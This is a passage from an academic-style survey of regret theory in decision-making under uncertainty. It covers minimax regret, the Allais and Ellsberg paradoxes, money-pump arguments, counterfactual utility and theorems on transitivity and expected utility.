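Under maximin payoff, an older cautious rule, the agent picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. With several priors, the rule becomes maximin expected utility, and the agent picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. If the robot has no information about the stairs, it goes back under both versions, because going back guarantees a payoff of at least 0.

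Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe a central objection to maximin payoff, that it depends only on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. Suppose there is a third possible state, in which the client is bankrupt and the robot loses 20,000 whatever it does. Every option now has the same worst payoff, so maximin payoff no longer favours any of them. If the options' payoffs in that state differed by one unit, that difference would determine the choice, even with 10,000 units at stake in the other states. Minimax regret handles this case better. The robot cannot improve its result if the client is bankrupt, so that state brings no regret and the robot still checks.

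The regret rules also satisfy a version of the independence axiom. Suppose that, whichever option the agent picks, it gets that option only with probability t and otherwise gets some fixed option h. In each state, the benchmark and the realised utility both include (1 − t) · u(h(s)), which cancels when the agent subtracts one from the other. Every regret is therefore multiplied by t, and the ranking stays the same. Under maximin expected utility, the ranking can change, because h may offset the risks of one option but not of another.

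The drawback is that the ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. Halpern and Leung give the robot a fourth option, with twice the gains and twice the losses of carrying on. If there is one broken cupcake, the benchmark is now 20,000. The largest regret becomes 14,999 for checking and 20,000 for going back, but stays at 10,000 for carrying on. The robot therefore switches from checking to carrying on because of an option it does not take. Under maximin expected utility, the ranking of two options never depends on the other options. Under the regret rules, a new option can change the ranking only if it does better than every existing option in at least one state.

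Whether this is a defect depends on what the agent is trying to do. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a rational agent facing ambiguity should look for robust choices instead of trying to avoid ambiguity. In his view, how robust a choice is depends on its context, so an agent may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. This defence is plausible if the agent wants to stay close to the best available result, but less convincing if it only cares about how many cupcakes reach the client.

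### The Ellsberg urn with one prior

With 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones in the urn, most of Ellsberg's respondents preferred red to black, but black or yellow to red or yellow. Pairwise regret theory cannot produce this pattern with one prior. Give the prize a utility of 1 and a losing bet a utility of 0. The net advantages are:

- Red over black: p(red) · Q(1) + p(black) · Q(−1) + p(yellow) · Q(0) = [p(red) − p(black)] · Q(1).
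- Black or yellow over red or yellow: p(red) · Q(−1) + p(black) · Q(1) + p(yellow) · Q(0) = [p(black) − p(red)] · Q(1).

Yellow contributes nothing to either sum, since Q(0) = 0. The agent prefers red in the first choice only if red is more probable than black, and prefers black or yellow in the second only if red is less probable than black. The shape of Q doesn't matter because every gap in utility is the same size.

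The theory could explain the Allais choices by assuming separate draws, but that assumption does not help here. If separate draws settled the bets on red and on black, red alone would win with probability p(red) · [1 − p(black)] and black alone with probability p(black) · [1 − p(red)]. The difference between these probabilities is again p(red) − p(black), and the same reasoning applies to the second pair of bets.

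### The Ellsberg urn with several priors

Now let the probability of black be anything from 0 to 2/3, and suppose the agent minimises its worst expected regret. The result depends on the menu:

| Bet on | Chance of winning | Worst expected regret, each pair as its own menu | Worst expected regret, all four bets as the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| black | 0 to 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
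| red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When each pair is its own menu, an agent that bets on red misses out if the ball is black, which could have a probability as high as 2/3. If it bets on black, it misses out only if the ball is red, which has probability 1/3, so it bets on black, the colour with unknown odds. The second pair has the same regrets as the first, so the agent bets on black or yellow. An expected utility maximiser who thinks black is more likely than red would make both choices. The second choice matches the Ellsberg pattern, but the first is the opposite of what most of Ellsberg's respondents chose.

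When the menu contains all four bets, at least one bet wins whichever colour is drawn, so the benchmark is always 1 and a bet's expected regret is its chance of losing. In the first pair, that chance is 2/3 for red and could be as high as 1 for black, so the agent bets on red. In the second pair, it is 1/3 for black or yellow and could be as high as 2/3 for red or yellow, so the agent bets on black or yellow, which completes the Ellsberg pattern.

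Ellsberg assumes that each pair of bets is its own menu when he argues that regrets cannot explain his pattern. If all four bets are on the menu, their payoffs on a yellow ball are no longer all equal, so drawing one brings a regret of 1 for both bets in the first pair and 0 for both bets in the second.

Adding just a bet on yellow to the first pair raises the benchmark to 1 whichever colour is drawn, so the menu does not need all four bets. The worst expected regret is then 2/3 for red and 1 for each of the other two, so the agent switches from black to red, although it would not choose yellow. In the second pair the benchmark was already 1. Stoye proposes using such shifts to detect ambiguity. With a single prior, the menu does not affect how an agent that minimises expected regret ranks its options, so if the ranking shifts when an unchosen option is added, the agent must have more than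 one prior.

Using the wider menu for Ellsberg's bets requires an extra assumption about what people compare their results with. When Halpern and Leung widen the menu, their examples add options that the agent could once have had. Ellsberg's readers choose between red and black before they see the second pair of bets, and nobody offers them a bet on yellow alone. They may imagine such a bet and regret not having it, but the wider menu assumes that they do.

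Regret also contributes very little to this explanation. When the benchmark is the same in every state, minimising the worst expected regret is the same as maximising the worst expected utility. Maximin expected utility produces the Ellsberg pattern without the wider menu, because the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black in the first choice, and 2/3 for black or yellow and 1/3 for red or yellow in the second. The agent's caution about the probabilities explains the pattern, and the wider menu is needed only to stop regret from disrupting it.

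Both rules are also too cautious when the agent takes every proportion seriously. Suppose the urn held just one red ball along with the 60 others. An agent with the wider menu would still bet on red, because there might be no black balls at all. Ellsberg reported that many people stayed with the known colour after he took away one red ball, but he expected them to switch at some point if the odds kept getting worse. His own rule allows for this. It scores each option at

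ρ · (expected utility under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) · (lowest expected utility),

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's confidence in its estimate. If the agent's best estimate is that black and yellow are equally common, and ρ is 1/4, it prefers red to black as long as there are at least eight red balls. With the original 30, and a utility of 6 for the prize, the scores are 2 for red, 0.5 for black, 2.5 for red or yellow and 4 for black or yellow. If ρ rises to 3/4, they become 2, 1.5, 3.5 and 4. The pattern remains, but the agent has less to lose by choosing the other bet.

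The weighted regret rule can produce a similar shift through learning. Suppose the agent starts with equal weights on all the proportions and then sees one black and one yellow ball, drawn with replacement from the 60. If x is the share of black balls among them, the updated weight is 4x(1 − x). With all four bets on the menu, the worst weighted regret is now about 0.67 for red and 0.70 for black in the first pair, and 0.33 for black or yellow and 0.40 for red or yellow in the second. The agent still chooses as Ellsberg's respondents did, but the margin has shrunk from 1/3 in each pair to about 0.04 in the first and 0.06 in the second. Ellsberg observed something like this with an urn of red and black balls in an unknown ratio. After a small, evenly split sample, people's usual choices were much the same, but they were somewhat less reluctant to bet on that urn.

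A theory may need to explain only a weak preference for known odds. In *How much ambiguity aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012) looked for the probabilities of red at which participants were indifferent between Ellsberg's known and unknown bets, and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary influence on participants' choices.

### When choosing the unknown option reveals a mistake

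Krähmer and Stone (2013), in *Anticipated regret as an explanation of uncertainty aversion*, treat an uncertain option as a compound, or two-stage, lottery. For an urn of unknown composition, the first stage settles the mix of balls and the second is the draw. The agent's utility depends on how its chosen option performed relative to the option that would have been best in hindsight. Choosing the uncertain option reveals something about the first stage, which can change the agent's view of what it should have done.

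Ellsberg's other example, with two urns, shows how this could work. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather draw from the known urn whichever colour wins. Suppose that red wins a prize worth 1 and that the agent thinks the unknown urn is equally likely to hold 75 red balls or 25. Either urn then gives a 1/2 chance of winning. After the draw, the agent re-estimates how likely each urn was to produce a red ball. Its regret is the amount by which the other urn now looks better than the one it chose, and it subtracts k times this regret from its payoff.

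- *It draws from the known urn.* The ball tells it nothing about the unknown urn. Both chances are still 0.5, so it has no regret even if it loses.
- *It draws a red ball from the unknown urn.* It wins, and the probability that the urn holds 75 red balls rises to 3/4. The chance of red in that urn now looks like 0.625, which is better than 0.5, so it has no regret.
- *It draws a black ball from the unknown urn.* It loses, and the chance of red in that urn now looks like 0.375. The known urn would have been better by 0.125.

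The third case has probability 1/2, so the unknown urn has an expected regret of 0.0625 and the known urn has none. The agent therefore prefers the known urn for any positive k. By symmetry, it makes the same choice if black wins. An expected utility maximiser could not strictly prefer the known urn both times, because it would have to assign both red and black a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn.

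A proportional penalty affects this agent's choice even with one prior, because the urn it picks affects what it learns and therefore its benchmark. Learning more cannot lower the average value of the option that looks best afterwards, so picking an urn that reveals more tends to raise the benchmark.

Krähmer and Stone prove that certain conditions are sufficient for regret to produce uncertainty aversion. In the two-urn example, a loss has to be informative enough to make the other urn look better. If the agent thought the unknown urn held either 51 red balls or 49, losing would hardly change its opinion of the urn, and the expected regret would almost disappear.

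The regret explanation also requires that what the agent learns depends on which urn it chooses. Suppose the experimenter always draws a ball from the unknown urn and shows it to the agent, whichever urn the agent bets on. An agent that picked the known urn would regret its choice whenever that ball was red, and its expected regret would also be 0.0625. The preference for the known urn would vanish, although the agent would know no more about the odds when it chose. Neither Ellsberg's rule nor maximin expected utility predicts this change, so an experiment could distinguish the regret explanation from both.

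The same condition is a problem in the three-colour urn, where a single draw settles every bet. If the agent sees the ball, it learns the same thing whichever bet it made and the effect disappears, so the explanation works only if the agent learns no more than whether it won. Suppose it thinks the urn is equally likely to contain no black balls or 60. Losing a bet on black then makes black look like the worse choice, while losing a bet on red gives no information about how many balls are black. The bet on black and the bet on red or yellow each carry an expected regret of 1/9, and the two bets with known odds carry none. The agent therefore chooses red over black, and black or yellow over red or yellow, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did.

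## The case against counting forgone outcomes

Both kinds of regret theory are meant to justify choices that many thoughtful people make. Defenders of expected utility reply that thoughtful people can make mistakes, and that a theory can reproduce a mistake without justifying it. Savage is their best example, because he made the Allais choices himself and then reversed one of them.

### How Savage corrected himself

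Allais put his two choices to Savage over lunch at the Paris colloquium of 1952, where Savage was presenting his axioms. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage picked A in the first choice and D in the second, and that two years later he could still explain their appeal. In the first choice, a chance of a very large fortune instead of a large one did not seem to make up for even a small risk of ending up with nothing. In the second, the chances of winning were nearly the same, so the bigger prize looked better.

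His correction used the hundred tickets, with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. He set aside tickets 12 to 100, which affect neither choice. On the other eleven, both problems offer the same choice between an outright gift of $500,000 and a gamble that wins $2.5 million on ten tickets and nothing on one. He found that he would keep the gift, and concluded that he preferred A to B and C to D.

As Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct it, Savage arrived at his preference for C by combining two attitudes he already had. He preferred the gift on the assumption that one of the eleven tickets would come up, and was indifferent on the assumption that one of the others would. He did not start from the premise that rationality required him to prefer C, and the philosopher John Broome has questioned whether believing such a premise can bring about the preference. The result still depended on Savage's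 taste. The clash between A and D shows that one of them must be given up, but not which one. Someone who would rather have the gamble than the gift should keep D and give up A.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed that a way of choosing is rational for a person who sees it analyzed and does not wish to change it. By that test, Savage's first answers were irrational for him, but Allais's were rational for Allais, as were those of Ellsberg's colleagues who kept their answers after reconsidering.

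Savage's argument also has less force against regret than against other explanations of the Allais pattern. He offered the hundred-ticket lottery as one way of carrying out the gambles, and the regret-averse agent in the earlier calculation agrees with him about that lottery. The agent disagrees with him only when separate draws settle C and D. His argument works best against people who consider only each gamble's own prizes and odds.

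### Only what can still happen

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, looks for a standard that depends less on what each person is willing to live with. In his view, a rational agent avoids consequences it could have predicted it would regret. In an example he borrows from Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. Then he realises that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car.

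Hammond represents decisions as trees in which the agent chooses the branch at some points and a lottery or an uncertain event determines it at others. He proves that an agent's preferences let it avoid predictably regrettable consequences in every finite tree if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy the independence axiom and a strict form of the sure-thing principle. Under some further conditions, the agent must maximise expected utility with a single prior, which rules out the Allais and Ellsberg patterns.

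The underlying idea, consequentialism, is that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. To apply it to the Allais tickets, suppose someone first checks whether the winning ticket is among numbers 12 to 100. If it is, the agent gets a fixed prize; otherwise, the agent chooses between a sure million and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million.

- *Choosing after the check.* The fixed prize is now out of reach, so its size should not matter. The agent should make the same choice whether that prize was a million or nothing.
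- *Choosing before the check.* Each plan leads to the same consequences as before, so the agent should choose as it would have done afterwards.

The early decision is the choice between A and B if the fixed prize is a million, and between C and D if it is nothing. Anyone who takes A should therefore take C. An agent can resist this conclusion only by treating the timing of the decision as relevant or by caring about a risk that has already passed.

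Hammond distinguishes predictable regret from the kind that Bell, Loomes and Sugden describe. The car buyer could have seen his error before he signed, whereas someone who loses a good bet has only had bad luck. If losing also hurts, Hammond treats the hurt as part of the consequence, so the utility function can include it. His theorem therefore allows painful feelings to count. It conflicts with pairwise regret theory over independence and transitivity.

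### Paying to switch there and back

In *Zut Allais!*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that an agent with Allais preferences will pay to undo its own choices. His agent prefers a certain $24,000 to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. At noon someone rolls a hundred-sided die. If the number is above 34, the agent gets nothing. Otherwise the payment depends on a switch, which starts at A. Setting A pays $24,000, and setting B pays $27,000 with probability 33/34.

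1. Before noon, the agent has a 34% chance of $24,000 under A and a 33% chance of $27,000 under B. It pays a penny to move the switch to B.
2. The die comes up 12, so the game continues.
3. Setting A now pays $24,000 for certain, so the agent pays another penny to move the switch back.

The agent ends up where it started, but two cents poorer. Yudkowsky argues that what is certain now was only probable earlier, so an agent that gives certainty special value will change its ranking as news arrives. He recommends using the same comparison for both problems. If the difference between $24,000 and nothing matters more than 33 times as much as the difference between $27,000 and $24,000, the agent should choose A both times. If it matters less than that, the agent should choose B both times.

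The trades work only on an agent that does not look ahead, because one that expected to switch back would not pay the first penny. The agent must also ignore its earlier plan after noon, since a resolute agent would leave the switch at B. Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the trick works only once, because the exploiter would have to take the certainty away before repeating it, and the agent would resist that. This limits the agent's losses, but it is still odd to pay twice and end up in the same place.

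Yudkowsky also assumes that the agent ranks gambles by their prizes and probabilities alone. Pairwise regret theory does not. Suppose utility equals money in thousands of dollars, and Q(d) = d² for positive d:

| Choice | Score for the $24,000 option | Score for the $27,000 option |
|---|---|---|
| certain $24,000 or 33/34 chance of $27,000 | 1/34 × 576 ≈ 16.9 | 33/34 × 9 ≈ 8.7 |
| 34% or 33% chance, separate draws | 0.228 × 576 ≈ 131 | 0.218 × 729 + 0.112 × 9 ≈ 160 |
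| the switch before noon | 0.01 × 576 ≈ 5.8 | 0.33 × 9 ≈ 3.0 |

The first two rows show the Allais pattern. In the third row, both settings depend on the same noon roll, so the agent leaves the switch at A. It still prefers A after noon, and Yudkowsky earns nothing.

*Money-Pump Arguments*, a defence of the expected-utility axioms, describes a trap for agents that look ahead. This version uses the original Allais options and illustrative fees. A fair coin gives the agent C on heads and B on tails. After the toss, an exploiter will offer to swap C for D, or B for A, for a $2 fee. An agent with Allais preferences would accept either offer. But before the toss, "C or B" and "D or A" give the same chances: 5% of five million, 50% of one million and 45% of nothing. The agent foresees that it will spend $2 without improving its chances, so before the toss it pays $1 to stop the exploiter from making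 the offers, even though it could keep the original gamble for free by turning them down.

This argument assumes that lowering a gamble's prizes while keeping the chances the same makes it worse. The regret-averse agent in the earlier Allais calculation rejects that principle when separate draws settle C and D. It refuses to pay the $1, waits for the toss and then pays the $2, because D compares well with C and A compares well with B. Its defender can say that it has bought better comparisons, but must also accept that it has wasted $2 when judged by what it is likely to end up with.

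### Ellsberg choices as a misplaced habit

Hammond's theorem also rules out the Ellsberg choices, but Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), explain why sensible people might make them. In everyday life, when one person does not know the odds, somebody else often does. A stranger who proposes a bet on the contents of an urn may have filled it. Avoiding such bets is a sound habit, and people bring it into the laboratory, where nobody is trying to cheat them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that economists should not rebuild the theory of rational choice around a misapplied rule of thumb. They add that agents built to make Ellsberg choices can behave absurdly in other settings, such as by letting sunk costs sway them or refusing free information.

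A simple precaution supports their view. In Ellsberg's two-urn problem, someone who distrusts the unknown urn but can choose which colour to bet on can toss a coin to decide. This gives a chance of winning of exactly one half, the same as with the known urn, even if the unknown urn is rigged.

Marciano Siniscalchi replied that the strange behaviour reflects a real trade-off. An agent may turn down information because it foresees that the information would lead it away from a plan it now thinks best. Nehring defended robust choice in the same exchange. The habit explanation also has trouble with people who kept their answers after thinking about the axioms, since reflection ought to weaken a misapplied habit. Savage was one of them, despite his second thoughts about Allais. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation may therefore fit most people's first answers but not Savage's considered one.

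### "Nothing, having passed up a sure million"

Some defenders of expected utility reconcile the Allais choices with the theory by describing the loss with B as "nothing, having passed up a sure million". This works only if the regret is large enough. Take the utilities from the earlier example, 0 for nothing, 1 for a million and 1.5 for five million, and let r be the amount by which regret lowers the utility of losing with B. The expected utility of B is then 1.04 − 0.01r, so the agent takes A if r is greater than 4, which is more than four times the utility of the million. It still takes D over C, by 0.15 to 0.11. If five million has a utility of only 1.2, however, r just has to exceed 1.

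The word "sure" is essential here. When the same ticket determines the outcomes of both C and D, an agent that chooses D and loses on ticket 1 also feels regret. If that regret also lowers utility by r, an agent with r above 4 chooses C. The agent still chooses D only if it minds passing up a *guaranteed* million more than passing up one that happened to be on the ticket.

If forgone outcomes count as part of an outcome, almost any preferences can escape criticism. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of a professor who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. A dean offers him three swaps in turn, charging $20 for each, and he ends up paying $60 to get his first contract back. But if the professor counts "the full post, when the assistant post was on offer" and "the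 full post, when the associate post was on offer" as different outcomes, his preferences no longer form a cycle and violate no axiom.

In 1991, Broome proposed limiting such distinctions by counting two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could prefer one to the other. *Money-Pump Arguments* adopts a similar rule and adds that it is irrational to care whether one could have kept the same thing for free. On this view, the professor cannot excuse his payments by pointing out that he could have kept his first contract.

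Regret has a better claim to pass Broome's test, at least when the agent will feel it. A painful feeling is part of what actually happens, and avoiding it is as reasonable as avoiding a headache. An agent that only calculates regret has no such feeling to avoid, so it needs another reason to care. Given Broome's limit, critics cannot call the Allais choices irrational by appealing to the consistency axioms alone. They must first say what a rational agent may care about, which is the point in dispute.

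The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits Broome with the worry that redescription leaves the agent with preferences over impossible objects. Savage's framework requires the agent to rank any two options built from the outcomes. The agent must therefore compare "nothing, having passed up a sure million" with a sure ten dollars, even though nobody who faces only those two options has a sure million to pass up. Hammond's theorem has the same problem because it covers every finite tree, including trees in which nobody offers the million. The redescribed theory keeps its formula, but some of the choices that are supposed to give the formula meaning could never arise.

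### When what might have been matters

In *Regret, Recrimination and Rationality* (1985), Sugden defended regret against the charge of irrationality. He distinguished regret, the painful comparison between what is and what might have been, from recrimination, the self-blame of a person who thinks they chose badly. The charge fits recrimination better. Someone who made a good bet and lost has nothing to blame themselves for, and if they expect to blame themselves anyway, they have a reason to work on that habit. But they can still wish they had chosen differently, and feel the loss more keenly, without believing the bet was a mistake. Their case differs from that of Hammond's car buyer, who did make an error.

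Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, argue that what might have been can matter even apart from regret. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal need and equal rights to it. Many people think the hospital should draw lots. If Ann gets the kidney and Bob dies, the outcome is a little less bad because Bob had a chance. Expected utility theory cannot rank a fair lottery above both outcomes if the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", because the lottery's expected utility is the average of their two utilities, and an average cannot exceed both.

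Defenders of the axioms often appeal to the idea that only what actually happens has value. Samuelson argued in 1952 that since a coin cannot land both heads and tails, what one would get on tails should not affect the choice of what to get on heads. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this conflates two conditions. *Separability* requires ignoring states in which the options have the same outcome. *Ethical actualism* is the claim that the value of what happens does not depend on what could have happened. Neither implies the other. In pairwise regret theory, the agent ignores states in which the two options have the same outcome but counts forgone outcomes in the rest. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, the agent values only what happens but violates separability by giving extra weight to the worse states when evaluating a gamble. Such an agent can make the Allais choices without any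 regret.

Bradley and Stefánsson build their alternative on the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In his theory, the desirability of a proposition A is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each would be if A were true:

Des(A) = Σ Des(w) · P(w given A), summed over possible worlds w.

Bradley and Stefánsson extend Jeffrey's theory by letting propositions describe what would have happened otherwise. "I gambled and got nothing, and would have been sure of a million" can then be less desirable than "I gambled and got nothing, and would probably have got nothing anyway". An agent who ranks them this way can make the Allais choices and still maximise desirability. Bradley and Stefánsson show that, given the rest of Jeffrey's theory, desirability takes the expected-utility form exactly when both separability and ethical actualism hold. They think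 it unreasonable to require either condition of every rational agent. Jeffrey accepted Savage's view that the Allais choices involve an error. The framework shows that an agent can coherently count forgone outcomes, but it doesn't determine which ones should count.

In his most forceful example, Yudkowsky replaces the $24,000 with 24,000 lives and asks whether the agent would sacrifice one life to throw the switch and another to throw it back. He says someone gambling for fun may pay for a warm feeling of certainty, but not when other people's lives depend on the choice. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks regret should count because it feels bad. A decision-maker's distress is hardly worth a life, yet a convex Q makes regret grow faster than the number of lives forgone. The hospital's lottery does not have this problem, because Bob's chance at the kidney was valuable for his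 sake, not as a comfort to the person who allocated it.

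## Can regret-sensitive preferences be consistent?

Bradley and Stefánsson give every prospect a single desirability, so an agent that accounts for forgone outcomes in their way can always rank its options. Pairwise regret theory compares options two at a time, so an agent that follows it may be unable to rank them all. The agent that chose the likely bet but priced the long shot higher, for example, had circular preferences. Preferences can also form a simpler cycle among three options with identical odds.

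### A circle of three options

The three states below are equally likely, and the payoffs are in dollars:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each option pays $1, $2 or $3 with probability one third, so an expected utility maximiser is indifferent between them. Now suppose that utility equals money and Q(d) = d³. Compared with B, A is $1 behind in states 1 and 2 and $2 ahead in state 3. Leaving out the common probability of one third, the net advantages are:

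- A over B: (−1)³ + (−1)³ + 2³ = 6.
- B over C: (−1)³ + 2³ + (−1)³ = 6.
- C over A: 2³ + (−1)³ + (−1)³ = 6.

The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because in each pair one big win outweighs two small losses. Any Q for which Q(2) differs from 2Q(1) produces a cycle, not just the cube, and the cycle reverses if Q(2) is less than 2Q(1).

A trader can charge the agent for each swap around the cycle. Suppose the agent holds A and the trader offers C in exchange for A plus 30 cents. After the fee, C is $1.70 ahead in state 1 and $1.30 behind in the other two. The agent accepts because 1.7³ ≈ 4.9 is more than 2 × 1.3³ ≈ 4.4. It then pays 30 cents to swap C for B, and another 30 cents to swap B for A. It now holds A again but is 90 cents poorer. The agent would accept any fee below about 33 cents per swap. At 30 cents per swap, it has paid $3.60 after four rounds, which is more than A's highest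 possible payoff.

An agent that sees all three options at once can avoid this. In Quiggin's version of the theory, the benchmark is $3 in every state. Each option falls short of that by $0, $1 and $2 in some order, so the agent is indifferent and won't pay for a swap.

Foresight can help too. Suppose the agent still compares options in pairs, but knows which three offers are coming and that the trader will leave as soon as it refuses one. It can then reason backwards. If it held B, it would pay for A, so accepting B in the second swap means ending up with A. It prefers C to A, so it would refuse B and keep C. The agent therefore pays 30 cents only once, to swap A for C, which it prefers.

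A more persistent trader can exploit even this agent. Suppose she makes three offers whatever happens, each time offering the option that the agent prefers to its current one. The agent will accept the last offer whatever it holds. At the second offer, refusing means ending up one step further round the circle and accepting means ending up two steps further, which it prefers. At the first, refusing means ending up with B and accepting means ending up with A, which it prefers to B. It therefore accepts all three offers and loses 90 cents, despite having foreseen every step. An agent that compared whole plans at the start and kept to its choice would not do this, since refusing every offer leaves it 90 cents better off in every state than accepting all three.

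Bikhchandani and Segal (2021) prove in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large* that if a pairwise regret agent departs from expected utility at all, it has circles among options arbitrarily close to any given one, and others among options that are far apart. We can build a nearby circle by adding a state in which A, B and C all pay the same amount. That state contributes Q(0) = 0, so the circle survives however likely the state is. Even if its probability is 99%, the agent with Q(d) = d³ will pay almost 20 cents a swap, because cubing gives a small certain fee very little weight relative to a rare gap of $2.

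Bikhchandani and Segal doubt that people who have cyclic preferences over a few dollars would also have them over their savings. They argue that the intuition that one large difference matters more than two differences half its size is convincing when the smaller differences are too small to notice, but that $4,000 is never too small to notice. They show that a more general regret rule, which does not simply average, can produce cycles among similar options and none among very different ones, or the reverse.

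### Why transitivity leads back to expected utility

If averaging causes the circles, another way of combining regrets might avoid them. Bikhchandani and Segal (2011) studied a much wider class of rules in *Transitive regret*. The agent compares outcomes x and y with a function ψ(x, y), which rises with x, falls with y and is zero when they are equal. This turns any pair of options into a list of gains and regrets with their probabilities. The agent then applies a continuous function V, of almost any form, to the list and weakly prefers the first option if the result is at least zero. Pairwise regret theory is the special case where V is the average.

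They prove that preferences of this kind are expected utility preferences if they are complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic. Complete means that the agent can compare any two options, and monotonic means that improving an outcome in some state, without worsening any other, makes the option better. So if regret affects the choices of an agent in this class, its preferences must be circular somewhere.

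The three-option circle contains the main idea of the proof. B is A with its payoffs shifted by one state, and C is B with the same shift. Because the states are equally likely, comparing A with B yields the same list of gains and regrets as comparing B with C, or C with A, so the agent must treat all three pairs alike, whatever V is. If it prefers A to B, it must also prefer B to C and C to A, which is a circle. Preferring B to A creates a circle in the other direction, so a transitive agent must be indifferent among the three. More generally, a transitive agent must be indifferent between any two options that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

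When V takes the average, indifference between A and B requires Q(2) = 2Q(1). The same argument applies to any three outcomes, so Q(x + y) must equal Q(x) + Q(y) for all gaps x and y. The only continuous functions with this property are straight lines, and with a straight-line Q, the preferences reduce to expected utility.

*Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (Chang and Liu, 2024) identifies a mistake in the published argument. The original paper states the indifference result as a separate proposition that assumes transitive and continuous preferences but omits completeness and monotonicity. Chang and Liu give two rules that satisfy the stated assumptions but not the conclusion. Under one, V is always −1, so the agent never ranks any option at least as high as another, or even as itself. Under the other, V is minus the average size of the gaps, so the agent ranks each option at least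 as high as itself but not as any other. Both rules are transitive because they make almost no comparisons, and for the same reason an agent could not use either to choose between A and B.

The theorem still holds because it assumed completeness, which both counterexamples violate. In *Errata*, Bikhchandani and Segal conceded that the proposition fails without completeness and restated it with the theorem's assumptions. That version is nearly trivial because its definition of continuity already makes options with the same odds equally good. In *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence*, Bikhchandani and Segal (2024) then proved the proposition with a weaker definition, under which two options count as close only if they pay nearly the same amount in nearly every state. They used the shifting argument for equally likely states and approximated all other cases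 by dividing the states into small equal pieces.

### Separate draws

The theorem covers options whose outcomes depend on the same states. If the agent only ever compares lotteries settled by separate draws, one regret-averse form of pairwise regret theory is transitive. It is the hyperbolic sine that Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan used for the Allais choices:

Q(d) = sinh(d/β) = ½ · (e^(d/β) − e^(−d/β)), where β is a positive constant.

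This works because an exponential of a difference splits into a product. With separate draws, the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y exactly when

E[e^(u(X)/β)] · E[e^(−u(Y)/β)] > E[e^(−u(X)/β)] · E[e^(u(Y)/β)],

where E stands for the expected value. Dividing both sides by the two terms with minus signs puts everything about X on one side and everything about Y on the other. Each lottery then has its own score,

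W = E[e^(u/β)] / E[e^(−u/β)],

and an agent that ranks lotteries by a fixed score cannot go round in circles. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan use a theorem of Fishburn's to argue that the form is also necessary for transitivity, with expected utility as the limiting case when β is very large. The agent can still violate the independence axiom.

This solution fails when the same draw settles all the options. With β = 1, sinh(2) is about 3.63 and 2 × sinh(1) is about 2.35, so the agent again prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If separate draws settled them, all three options would have the same W and the agent would be indifferent. A trader who can choose how to settle the gambles can therefore make the agent's preferences cyclic again.

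Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, question whether people compare the outcomes of independent lotteries one by one. A gambler who loses at roulette may wish he had played craps, but he is more likely to compare his loss with the game of craps as a whole than with each roll of dice he never saw. If agents compare each outcome with the whole rejected lottery, transitive preferences no longer have to be expected utility preferences and can, for example, be rank-dependent utility preferences. However, Bikhchandani and Segal construct a rule of this kind that violates transitivity. When transitivity holds, the agent can measure regret against the sure sum it finds as good as the rejected lottery.

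### Ranking an option together with what it forgoes

These results all assume that the agent should have one ranking of A, B and C. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026), written for statisticians who advise on treatments and policies, applies the consistency axioms to different objects. A physician choosing between a standard and an experimental drug may think it worse to kill a patient with the experimental drug than to give the standard drug to a patient whom the experimental one would have saved. A utility function can express this only if it includes what would have happened under the other drug.

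A counterfactual utility is a function ũ(d; y₀, y₁), where d is the decision and y₀ and y₁ are the outcomes that decisions 0 and 1 would bring. One outcome is realised and the other is forgone. The agent ranks decisions by the expected value of ũ, which generally depends on the joint distribution of y₀ and y₁, that is, on how likely each pair of outcomes is. Koch and colleagues let the agent rank combinations of a decision and a joint distribution of all the potential outcomes. They also allow for facts about the patient, such as age, and for policies that choose at random.

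The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies without change on this larger space. The agent's ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if the expected value of some counterfactual utility represents it.

The three-option circle shows how this is possible. In the larger space, "A, with B forgone" and "A, with C forgone" are different objects. The agent's ranking has two levels:

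- *Upper level:* A with B forgone, B with C forgone, C with A forgone.
- *Lower level:* B with A forgone, C with B forgone, A with C forgone.

Each pairwise choice moves the agent from the lower level to the upper one, and no object is above itself. Koch and colleagues have thus given a precise account of a kind of outcome redescription that Broome wanted to limit.

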